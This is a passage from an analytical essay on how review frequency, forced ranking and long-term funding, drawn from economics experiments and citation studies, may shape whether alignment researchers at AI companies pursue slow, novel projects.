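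This is probably the closest the theory comes to the claim about review cycles, but "short" in these contracts refers to how long the employer's promise lasts. The employer observes the work after each period under the long contract too, and Manso proves that an employer that wants exploration must tell the agent the result, because otherwise the agent can't know whether to continue with the new method. An employer that only wants exploitation does better to withhold the results.

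The worked example illustrates the value of feedback. Suppose that a review after 18 months could show for certain whether the slow project will succeed, and that nobody would lose their job over the result. In the 70% of cases where the project won't succeed, the researcher would spend the remaining three half-years on safe projects, worth a total of 2.4. The expected value would rise from 6 to 6 + 0.7 × 2.4, or about 7.7. This is an upper limit on what one review could add, because real reviewers are never that accurate and a mistaken warning could end a good project. Still, a company that stopped reviewing projects for three years would lose some value.

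Manso finds that the threat of dismissal can help exploration if an employee's main temptation is to do nothing, but harms it if the main temptation is to stay with the conventional method. A company would have to know which temptation its researchers face. Staying with the conventional method seems more likely for those who could easily produce another benchmark result.

### An experiment with lemonade stands

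In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district. The best location was the school, but it required a very different recipe and price, so people who moved there usually did badly at first.

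One group received a fixed wage. A second received half of its profits from all 20 periods, and a third received half of its profits from the last 10 periods only, so early failures did not reduce its pay. A fourth group was paid like the third, but the game would end after 10 periods if its early profits were too low. A fifth group faced the same condition but would receive a payment if the game ended early.

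| Pay scheme | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of early ending and a payment if it happened | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| The same as the first row, with a threat of early ending and no payment | 45% |
| Profits from all 20 periods | 40% |

All the groups learned their profits after every period and got some customer feedback, so the differences between them came from how the results affected their pay, not from how often they saw the results. In the first 10 periods, people paid only from later profits chose a location outside the business district 82% of the time if they faced no threat, and 47% of the time if they faced the threat without the payment.

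The experiment supports the direction of the effect Manso argued for more than any particular size. Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploring would earn more, and set a dismissal threshold that people could meet without exploring. A session lasted about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. An alignment researcher deciding what to do with three years has much more at stake and doesn't know whether a better option exists. However, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, found a similar pattern among biomedical scientists whose funder tolerated early failure.

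The more often people check their investments, the more losses they see, and in many experiments they take less risk as a result. Experiments also try to separate the effect of frequent feedback from the effect of being committed to a decision. In *Does Binding of Feedback Influence Myopic Loss Aversion?*, how long people had to stick with a decision had a strong effect, while how often they got feedback had a much weaker one. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) note in *A Stress Test of Myopic Loss Aversion* that some recent work suggests the pattern appears only in highly artificial settings. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) found that it reversed when people competed for a prize. The argument that frequent reviews favour safe projects should therefore not rely heavily on this pattern.

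### The cost of not reviewing

In Ederer and Manso's experiment, the fixed-wage group most resembles researchers whose results have no consequences. Its members were free to explore but did so less carefully. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the groups paid from profits, and 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of those paid only from later profits. Some still worked hard, and the group found the best location more often than people paid from their profits throughout, although that difference was only weakly significant.

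In the worked example, the slow researcher might work less hard with no reviews for three years, and this could cancel the benefit of patience. If their chance of success fell from 30% to below about 23%, the slow project would be worth less than the safe researcher's 4.5 under half-yearly reviews. Whether an alignment researcher would ease off that much depends on the person, and perhaps on how closely their colleagues work with them.

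*Midterm Review* (2026) examines when an employer should review a worker's performance. Its model is about getting people to work hard, not which projects they choose. A very early review does harm because it contains almost no information about effort. A late review is more informative but leaves less of the job in which to reward good work, so the best date lies between the two. For a slow research project, a review may have to come even later to be informative, since the reviewer has to judge the idea as well as the effort.

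A long review interval is of little use if researchers don't believe the company will stick to it. Manso notes that companies can give executives long-dated share options, but may have no verifiable measure of an ordinary employee's long-term performance to base a contract on. Without one, they have to rely on reputation and culture. Bank of America tried this when it set aside 25 branches to test new services and gave the team responsible a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to sell themselves to the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

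## What ranking colleagues against one another does to risk-taking

Under stack ranking, where the company fixes or expects the share of staff in each rating band, a researcher's reward depends on their colleagues' results as well as their own. A company that rates people against a standard can give all ten members of a team a good rating, but if it reserves the lowest band for a tenth of them, it has to put someone there even in a year when everyone did good work.

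Ranking colleagues against one another can make them more or less cautious, depending on which end of the ranking they care about. Someone who mainly fears the bottom band should choose safe work, but someone who mainly wants the top band may do better to choose risky work.

### Two projects with the same average

Economists call a contest that rewards people by rank a tournament. *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation* (McEntire, 2025) traces the case for ranking to Lazear and Rosen, who showed in 1981 that paying people by rank can work well when their output is hard to measure but easy to compare. In later economists' models, the contestants also choose how much risk to take.

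Suppose a company scores ten researchers from 0 to 10 in a review. Nine have steady projects, which score between 4 and 6 and average 5. The tenth can also choose a steady project, or can choose a bold one that is equally likely to score 0 or 10, which also averages 5. The company puts the two highest scorers in the top band and the lowest in the bottom band.

| The tenth researcher's project | Chance of top band | Chance of bottom band |
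|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 10% |
| Bold | 50% | 50% |

The bold project would be the better choice if the company rewarded only the top band, and the steady one would be better if it punished only the bottom band. With the bonus multiples that Angelo reports for Meta, the steady project would earn 124% of the base bonus on average and the bold one about 118%. Raising the top multiple from 200% to about 222% would make them equal. But a bad rating can also lead to someone losing their job, so most people would probably want an even higher multiple before choosing the bold project.

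The choice between a bold and a steady project also depends on what colleagues choose. If the other nine all had bold projects, a researcher with a steady one would almost never come last, but would reach the top band only about 2% of the time. Under a fixed standard, colleagues' choices would not affect the researcher's rating.

Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, worked out what happens when everyone can choose any spread of results around the same average. For a given number of contestants, results spread most widely when only the winner gets a prize, and least when everyone except the loser gets the same prize. They tested this on students at Wuhan University, who distributed 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, over scores from 0 to 50. The average score could not exceed 9. The students played 20 rounds, and those in groups of four competed for one of five sets of prizes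 with the same total:

| Prizes, from last place to first | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The rows fall in the order Fang and colleagues predicted, although the second and third did not differ significantly from each other, nor did the last two.

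In their model, penalising only the worst performer makes people more cautious, but extending the penalty to more of the lowest ranks gradually makes them bolder again. The wider penalty makes a middling result worth less and leaves the top prizes unchanged. All else equal, a company that threatens its bottom tenth should therefore get more caution than one that threatens its bottom third.

Studies of mutual funds provide some evidence for both effects outside the laboratory. Fang and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Kempf and others, which found that the risk of losing their jobs led fund managers to take less risk. They also cite Kim, who found that funds took less risk between 2000 and 2008 as rewards became less concentrated among the top-ranked funds.

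People who have fallen behind have more reason to take risks. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 finance professionals in which ranking them increased risk-taking among underperformers. A researcher having a poor half-year might likewise switch to a long-shot project, though switching research projects is much harder than switching investments.

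Ranking colleagues against one another can also lead them to take risks instead of working hard. In Hvide's model in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), employees choose both effort and risk, and they end up with too little effort and too much risk. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains why. The more luck decides who wins, the less an extra hour of work matters, so both contestants prefer to take more risk and work less. Overconfident people may take less risk, because they expect to win on ability and don't want the result to depend on luck.

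### The chance of a low rating in three years

A researcher who starts a three-year project under half-yearly reviews will receive six ratings before it ends. Suppose a tenth of staff fall in the bottom two bands each time, roughly the share Meta expects, and that the company hands out ratings at random. The chance of at least one low rating is then

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

or about 47%. So even a rule that affects only a tenth of people at a time could worry nearly everyone who plans three years ahead.

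People differ in ability, effort and the kind of work they do, and those differences last, so real ratings are not random. In *Cut to the Curve*, Bond (2025) studied a pharmaceutical company with 6,740 employees and a forced ranking. About 34% of the people who received one of its top two ratings in 2016 had also received one in 2015, compared with 4% of those rated as low performers in 2016. If the same people came bottom at every review, only 10% of staff would ever get a low rating, but 60% would if managers rotated the low ratings so that nobody got a second one.

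A researcher's own chance of a low rating matters more than the average. If reviews are twice-yearly and independent, someone with a 5% chance of a low rating at each review has a 26% chance of getting at least one in three years. If a slow project raises the chance at each review to 30%, the three-year chance rises to 88%.

Luck still plays a part, even when managers judge their own teams perfectly. McEntire simulated 994 engineers in teams of seven, where each manager had to name one person for dismissal. About 32% of those named were not among the weakest 15% of the company, only the weakest in a good team. When some managers attracted better staff than others, the figure rose to 53%. McEntire calls such outcomes "indistinguishable from random allocation", which is too strong, since choosing names at random would be wrong 85% of the time. But the simulation does show a problem for a safety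 team that has hired only excellent researchers, because it still has to rank someone last. Comparing people across teams could correct this, although McEntire argues that the most persuasive managers would then win the best ratings for their staff.

### Experiments and a field study

Experiments on forced ranking have mostly measured output and cooperation, not which projects people choose, and none of those described here involved AI researchers. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* reports a laboratory experiment in which supervisors rated workers, who then received bonuses. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more when supervisors had to vary their grades. The gain was less clear among people who had already worked under unrestricted ratings, and forced grades did harm when workers could easily sabotage one another.

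Sabotage is probably rare among alignment researchers, but failing to help a colleague may not be. *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) reports three experiments, each with 20 groups of three workers and a supervisor. In the first two, the workers put cards in order, and the supervisor divided €45 among them in each round. Some supervisors could split the money as they liked, while others had to give one worker €30, another €15 and the third nothing. In the third, which had a larger bonus pool, each worker knew something the others needed to answer a question and could share it in a chatroom the supervisor couldn't see.

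| Task and measure | Free split | Forced split |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone: time taken | 314 seconds | 274 seconds |
| Sorting cards as a team: time taken | 395 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Answering questions: words written in the chatroom | 63 | 41 |
| Answering questions: average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |

In these experiments, forced ranking made students sorting cards alone about 13% faster and teams working on the question task about 19% slower. Alignment research is more like the team task, at least where several people contribute to one large project. A researcher who spends an afternoon fixing a colleague's experiment may be helping that colleague overtake them in the ranking. But the students had known each other for a couple of hours at most, and colleagues who expect to work together for years may be more generous.

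At the company Bond studied, managers nominated about 26% of staff for the top two ratings, though the company's target was 20%. Executives downgraded 14% of the nominees, usually without the direct manager in the room, and tended to choose people whose managers had nominated several others. Having strong colleagues could therefore count against someone. Within 18 months, 16% of the downgraded employees had resigned, compared with 10% of the nominees who kept their rating. The two groups had similar ratings the previous year, and the downgraded employees had received larger bonuses on average. If an AI company lost alignment researchers in this way, it might also lose their unfinished projects.

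The evidence on creativity is thinner and more mixed. According to Corp-Intl's *Ranking Employees Hinders Creativity* (2022), Cardinaels and Feichter found that forced ratings were unlikely to improve performance and increased stress, which made people less creative. The problem was worst in jobs where performance is hard to measure objectively, such as conceptual alignment research. However, in a field experiment with a large life sciences company, Graff Zivin and Lyons (*The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*, 2020) got significantly more novel innovations by offering a single prize than by dividing the same money among the ten best entries. That fits the theory about large top prizes, but losing an innovation contest is a much smaller setback than a bad performance review, so the result may not carry over to companies that also punish the bottom band.

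### Microsoft

Microsoft is the best-known case of stack ranking, mostly because of journalism. In 2012, Kurt Eichenwald argued in *Vanity Fair* that the practice had contributed to the company's stagnation since 2000. Hyring's *Forced Ranking*, an online guide for employers, summarises the article as reporting that former employees described people joining groups they thought they could dominate instead of the teams where they would contribute most. Microsoft dropped the system in November 2013. McEntire writes that it did so after an internal assessment attributed toxic competition to the system, but cites Eichenwald's article, which came out the year before Microsoft made the change.

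Former employees are good witnesses to how the system felt and what they saw colleagues do, but they can't show how much of Microsoft's stagnation the system caused, since the company made many other decisions in those years. Nobody seems to have published data on what Microsoft's engineers worked on before and after the change.

The behaviour they described is still plausible, because it is a sensible response to the problem in McEntire's simulation. It also suggests that ranking could affect alignment research by changing which teams people join as well as which projects they choose. If the strongest researchers avoid one another, work that needs several of them may never start.

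### When winners train their successors

Competition can change the mix of research even if nobody changes projects in response to it. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 academic labs, each equally likely to be conservative or risky. In every round, a conservative lab has an 80% chance of a success worth one unit of credit. Risky labs succeed much less often, and many never do, but their successes are worth more. The oldest lab in a randomly chosen group then closes, and the lab with the most credit in another group produces a new lab that does the same kind of science.

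O'Connor found that picking larger groups, which makes competition fiercer, helped risky science. Most risky labs do badly, but a few collect more credit than any conservative lab, and only the very best labs reproduce when competition is fierce. In one set of runs, a risky success was worth ten times as much as a conservative one. Risky labs still earned less on average, about 0.5 units per round against 0.8, but they took over the community as often as conservative labs did.

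Conservative labs tended to dominate in simulation runs where success at risky science was hard to pass on, so that new risky labs usually had to draw their own chance of success instead of inheriting it. A student of Einstein, for example, may not make another discovery like Einstein's, though a student of an economist who models household bargaining can learn to build similar models.

At an AI company, the nearest equivalent of founding a lab is probably a promotion to a role with hiring and mentoring. A researcher promoted for building good benchmarks can teach new staff to build them, but one promoted for a surprising discovery may hire equally adventurous people who find nothing. The company will then let some of them go over the next few reviews.

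In O'Connor's model, labs accumulate credit over their whole lives, whereas a company may rank its researchers from scratch every six months. O'Connor notes that the model leaves out the pressure on young scientists to publish quickly to get a job, which might favour dependable projects.

### Quick gambles and slow ones

The bold project in the ten-researcher example had an advantage because its result, good or bad, was known by the time of the review. If the project took three years, it would score 0 at each of the first five reviews, and its researcher would rank last behind nine steady colleagues each time, however large the top prize was.

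Ranking with a generous top band may therefore encourage some risky work, like the emergent misalignment experiments, but discourage other risky work, like ARC's slower work on estimating rare failures. If so, the claim that reviews favour "safe and measurable" projects needs adjusting for companies with large top prizes, where reviews might favour projects that are measurable but risky.

Some risks that bring quick results are also worth less than they appear. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studies actions that improve performance immediately but may lead to a large loss later. Announcing a safety result before checking it properly would be one example. O'Connor describes a simulation by Smaldino and McElreath in which labs could save time by doing less to prevent false positives. Some of the careless labs were lucky enough to avoid the consequences, received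 the most credit and spread their methods. A company that ranks people every six months may pay a bonus for a result before anyone tries to reproduce it.

A manager who rates researchers against a standard can judge whether a project has made reasonable progress for its first year. In a ranking, the manager has to compare that progress with colleagues' finished results, and the researcher will rank lower as more of those colleagues choose projects they can finish before the review.

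## How novel research scores in its first years

Half-yearly reviews would do little harm to slow research if a project's early results reliably predicted its eventual value. Academic papers offer a way to check this, because they collect citations for decades and anyone can look up how many a paper had at each date. The largest such study covers every scientific field, though two of the others are confined to medicine and biomedical chemistry. Citations measure attention, which isn't the same as value, since researchers may cite a paper because it is wrong or because it describes a handy method. They still allow a direct comparison of early and late scores, though nobody seems to have made one for alignment research.

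### Measuring novelty

A fair test needs a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on how well the work turned out. Most researchers in this area treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, look at the journals in a paper's reference list. They pair each journal with every other and check whether any paper since 1980 had already cited the two together. A new pair counts for more if the journals are far apart:

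difficulty = 1 − cosine similarity

The similarity between two journals is close to 1 if recent papers cited them alongside mostly the same other journals, and 0 if none of those other journals were the same. A paper's novelty score is the sum of the difficulties of its new journal pairs.

Their example is a 2001 paper showing that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. One was *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, which had a similarity of 0.12, so the pair scored 0.88. The nine pairs together scored 6.89, enough to put the paper among the most novel 1% in its field. Other researchers later studied valproic acid as a cancer drug.

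Other studies look for new combinations of different things. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) looks for new links between chemicals, and *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) looks for new pairs of medical keywords. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also counts a paper as novel if it introduces a phrase that at least one later publication reuses.

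All these measures miss a good deal of novel work. As Wang and colleagues point out, a breakthrough can come from a new observation or instrument, without an unusual combination of sources. A surprising experiment like the one behind emergent misalignment might cite only the usual machine-learning papers and score zero. Much conceptual alignment work appears as online posts, which these databases mostly leave out. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) finds that peer review is the only method researchers generally accept across disciplines. That is a problem here because peer review is also being tested.

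### The same papers at six months and at ten years

Wang and colleagues scored 661,643 papers from 2001 for novelty. About 89% contained no new pair of journals. They compared the most novel 1% in each field with papers that had no new pair, adjusting for field, number of authors, number of references and international collaboration. The table gives the odds that a novel paper was among the most cited 1% in its field, relative to a comparable paper with no new pair. The first row covers only the calendar year of publication, by the end of which the average paper had been out for about six months.

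| Citations counted up to | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first year | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| End of the third year | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| End of the tenth year | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| End of the fifteenth year | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conventional papers are among the 1% most cited at six months, three years and ten years. Of 1,000 highly novel papers, about 7 would be in that group at six months, 10 at three years and 14 at ten years. A reviewer judging by citations would rate novel research worse than conventional research at six months, about equal at three years and better at ten years.

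These differences are between large groups and are of little use for predicting how any one paper will do. Even after ten years, about 986 of the 1,000 highly novel papers would not be in the top 1%. A manager could protect every unusual project for a decade, and most of them would still not have produced a paper that ranked that high.

Within their own fields, highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited for the first seven years, and they never gained a clear advantage there. Their later success came from other fields, where their odds of being in the top 1% by citations after 15 years were 95% higher than those of conventional papers. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) reports a similar pattern among papers that attracted intense attention after a very long wait, the most extreme of which became important in disciplines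 other than their own. So although a researcher's own team is the best judge of whether the researcher is working hard, it may not be the best judge of an unusual idea.

Low quality doesn't easily explain this pattern, since poor papers should not overtake good ones later. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors (average recent citations per article) about 17% lower than those of comparable papers, but this doesn't explain the whole delay, which remained even for novel papers in leading journals. Some of the delay may be the time an idea takes to reach another field, in which case the early reviewer lacks information but hasn't misjudged anything.

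*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) finds that early citations still predict a paper's later citations much better than the place of publication does. The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* describes a search through 450,000 articles indexed in 1980, which found few that were hardly cited for five years but widely cited over the next fifteen. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because the highly novel papers they studied had pulled ahead in citations by the fourth year, on average. The typical delay of a few years is short for a scientific career but covers six or more half-yearly reviews.

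A company's reviews also start earlier. Wang and colleagues measure time from a paper's publication, by which point its authors may have worked on it for years. A researcher six months into a project usually has no paper for others to cite.

### Whether the gamble pays

Novel papers are also more likely to fail. In Wang and colleagues' data, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of ending up among the most cited 10% instead of the middle 80%, and 15% higher odds of ending up among the least cited 10%. Those figures leave out projects that never produced a paper, which are probably more common when the idea is unusual.

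Foster and colleagues tried to estimate how much those missing failures matter. They used about 6.5 million abstracts, mostly in biomedicine, to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of published links repeated ones already in the network. Another 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. These shares hardly changed over the period, even though the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known links to 188 times.

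Papers with riskier content did better on average once they came out:

| Type of project | Average citations | Success rate needed to break even, if a repeat project succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| Adds a new link | 11.00 | 61% |
| Adds a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

The last column comes from setting each project's expected citations equal to the repeat project's. For example, a project that adds a new link needs a success rate at least 76% as high as the repeat project's (8.38/11.00). The 80% is only an illustration. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed often enough, and concluded that a scientist who wanted only citations should stick to known links. But they could not see the projects that failed, so they were judging how often risky research fails without having measured it.

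Some scientists take the risk anyway, and Foster and colleagues think the most likely reason is the chance of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry published new links and new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. A large top prize in a tournament has a similar effect, but a scientific prize may come decades after the work, so a half-yearly bonus can't reward the same kind of gamble.

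### Reviewers who read the work

Managers at AI companies don't seem to rate people by counting citations, since none of the companies' published documents mentions it. They read the work, or hear about it from someone who has. Research on grant proposals is a closer comparison, because a grant reviewer, like a manager assessing a three-year project in its first year, has to judge a plan before anyone knows the result.

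Boudreau and colleagues took over part of a real grant competition for ideas on endocrine diseases, held at an American medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers and gave each 15 of the 150 proposals, with the names removed. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate uses the 689 of 2,130 reviews for which they had enough information about the applicant. The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score, so reviewers seem to like new ideas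 up to a point.

Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, and they were no more lenient toward novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Safety researchers might therefore not get a fairer hearing if other safety specialists calibrated their ratings, since specialists might rank the projects more accurately and still mark down the strangest ones. However, all the reviewers were medical researchers, so the experiment can't show how specialists compare with product managers.

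Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random but could not randomize how novel each proposal was. The most novel proposals may have been worse on average, and nobody followed them up to check. If so, their low scores were correct, although a funder might still want to support a few such projects because one occasionally becomes a great success.

The European Union created the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund that kind of project. The ERC supports "high risk/high gain" research through five-year grants averaging about €2 million, and it reminds its panels of that aim. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied 8,717 applications from 2007 to 2013. They could not read the proposals, so they checked the applicants' publication records and found that about 14% had published a highly novel paper in the previous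 five years.

These applicants did worse than others with similar records in the same fields and countries. The estimated penalty would reduce a 10% chance of a grant to about 7%. The raw success rates show no strong bias, but these applicants were also more likely to have highly cited papers, which panels strongly favoured. The penalty was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues used a looser definition of novelty, which fits Boudreau and colleagues' finding that the most extreme ideas are penalised most.

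Each ERC panel first sifts 100 to 200 short proposals and CVs, then examines the shortlisted applicants' full proposals with advice from outside experts. Veugelers and colleagues expected the penalty to be larger in the quick first stage, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. They also report a larger penalty for early-career applicants than for established ones, but when they allowed for highly cited papers, that gap was well within the margin of error.

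Early-career applicants in the study who reached the second stage and then failed became less likely to publish highly novel papers over the next five years, while those who won grants became slightly more likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret the decline as a "lesson learned" that taking risks is not rewarded. However, the decline was only marginally significant and disappeared under the looser definition of novelty. The unsuccessful applicants also had less money to try new things, which might explain the decline instead.

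Evidence from other funders is mixed. Veugelers and colleagues cite a study of a Swiss programme for breakthrough research, which found that scientists inclined towards novel work were more likely to apply but less likely to win funding. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, describe a Japanese study in which projects with competitive grants were more novel on average than those with internal funding, though only among high-status scientists.

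### Whether machine learning is faster

Machine-learning researchers post their papers online as soon as they finish them, and others may build on the results within weeks. If recognition comes that quickly, a six-month review might reflect it.

Citations often take longer than a review cycle to accumulate. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. In computer vision, the fastest subfield, papers that reached 25 citations, which is close to the typical total, took an average of about 800 days to do so, or more than four half-yearly reviews. Citation sped up considerably over those 25 years, so recent papers probably get there sooner.

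No study appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' comparison on machine-learning papers, and the usual tools work poorly for the field. Ke and colleagues' data leave out conference proceedings, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work. *NoveltyRank* (2025) measures novelty in 60,294 AI papers, but it treats acceptance at a leading conference as the sign that a paper is novel, so it can't be used to test whether conference reviewers reject novel work.

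Early citations may also be a poor measure of a paper's merit. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) finds that citations are more unequally distributed among preprints (papers posted before peer review) than among journal articles, and suggests that social factors may be partly responsible. If well-known authors get noticed first, an early score partly measures their reputation. According to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), scientific papers that use AI methods gain citations faster than other papers at first, but their citation rate then falls faster, and in the long run the two groups follow much the same course. A reviewer who extrapolated from the early trend would overestimate how often the AI papers will be cited.

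Striking empirical alignment work probably gets recognition quickly. OpenAI's follow-up to the emergent misalignment paper came about four months later. But online posting only shortens the time between publishing a result and other people using it. ARC's delay was different, because its method for estimating rare failures was public from 2022 but still unproven. A reviewer in 2023 could not have found out whether it would work, even by polling every expert in the field.

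## What happens when scientists get longer appointments and grants

An employer can wait longer to judge a project when early results are a poor guide to its value. But researchers might spend the extra time on the same safe projects. The best evidence on how they use the time comes from American biologists. Some received long appointments with a lenient first review, while similar colleagues had to keep renewing ordinary grants.

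### Two ways of funding a biologist

Most academic biologists in the United States depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Its standard grant, the R01, pays for a specific project, and review panels often want substantial preliminary evidence before they award it. In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that if he had not produced good data in time, his NIH funding "would have come to an abrupt end".

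Azoulay and colleagues, who retell this story, wanted to know whether more scientists would gamble if failure cost them less. They studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that supports leading biologists at their own universities. Its terms differed from the NIH's in several ways at once:

| | NIH R01 grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | three to five years | usually five years |
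| What the money supports | a particular project | a person, who can change projects |
| First review | like any other | lenient |
| If renewal fails | funding stops | two more years of funding |
| Feedback | uneven written critiques | questions from a panel of eminent scientists, and annual meetings |

Howard Hughes investigators believed that their first review was lenient, and Azoulay and colleagues found support for this. About 15% of appointments ended at the first review, and 28% of the remaining ones ended at the second. A scientist's output had no detectable effect on the first decision, but at the second, each additional paper among the most cited 1% raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points. Howard Hughes therefore still judged results, but for most investigators it delayed the serious judgement until about the tenth year.

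The difference in formal length was much smaller. Azoulay and colleagues use three years as the typical R01 term, while *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) gives four to five years and calls shorter grants uncommon. Any large difference between the two groups is therefore unlikely to come from term length alone.

### Finding comparable scientists

Howard Hughes chooses people who have already done outstanding work, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would reveal very little about the programme. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. These prizes were worth roughly a third of an R01, so the winners still needed NIH money. Even so, the groups were unevenly matched. Before their appointments, the 73 Howard Hughes investigators in the study averaged 8.5 papers among the most cited 1%, compared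 with 3.7 for the prize winners.

To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability p of becoming an investigator from their record as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, sex, career age and type of research. They dropped four investigators whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. That left 69 investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 348 prize winners. Each prize winner then received a weight of

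p / (1 − p)

relative to one for each investigator. A prize winner with an even chance of appointment counted as one person, while someone with a 10% chance counted as a ninth of a person.

In their preferred method, they compared changes in output:

effect = average change among investigators − weighted average change among prize winners

This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as talent or ambition, but not a difference that was about to emerge. If the selection panel could spot people who were about to do something adventurous, those people might have done it without the appointment.

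### More hits, more flops and a long wait

The programme's estimated effect was largest for the most cited papers. The first column of results below adjusts for basic characteristics such as career age, but not for how the Howard Hughes Medical Institute selected scientists.

| Papers counted | Increase before correcting for selection | Increase by the preferred method |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 39% |
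| Most cited 25% | 67% | 31% |
| Most cited 5% | 108% | 55% |
| Most cited 1% | 162% | 97% |

With only 69 investigators, these figures are imprecise. The standard error for the last figure implies a 95% range from about 23% to 215%. The direction is fairly certain, but "nearly doubled" is a rough estimate.

The investigators also had more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues define as papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. They put the increase at 35% and treat it as evidence of riskier research, since a panel that merely picked rising stars should not have produced more failures. This is a good argument, but people who publish more will usually have more flops too. Across three comparisons with different weightings, the increase was 31% to 41% for flops and 25% to 52% for all papers, so an investigator's typical paper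 was about as likely to flop as a prize winner's. The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain by volume, because it was much larger than the increase in output.

After their appointments, investigators used newer medical keywords in their papers and repeated fewer of their old ones. Before any adjustment, 8.5% of the keywords in their later work had also appeared in their earlier work, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. A wider range of journals also cited them. All of this could happen even if none of the new projects succeeded, so it is more direct evidence of exploration in the choice of projects than citation counts are.

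For about three years after the appointments, the investigators and the prize winners published at similar rates. For a while the prize winners had slightly more papers among the most cited 5%, although that gap could easily be chance. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. Anyone who had evaluated the programme at the end of year three, the equivalent of six half-yearly reviews at an AI company, would have concluded that it had no effect.

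Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this delay. Some had been eager to start on a new disease or laboratory animal immediately, but others said they waited until their first renewal to branch out. Those who waited may not have fully trusted the lenient review until they had been through it.

### Money, prestige and selection

Howard Hughes investigators had much more money than scientists funded by the NIH, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar. This is probably the most serious objection to crediting the lenient terms for the investigators' success. A larger laboratory can try more things, which may account for some of the extra hits.

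Azoulay and colleagues reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce, because doubling a laboratory's budget won't double its supply of ideas. They add that money less easily explains why investigators changed subjects. But money could still be part of the reason, since starting on a new subject often requires new equipment and staff.

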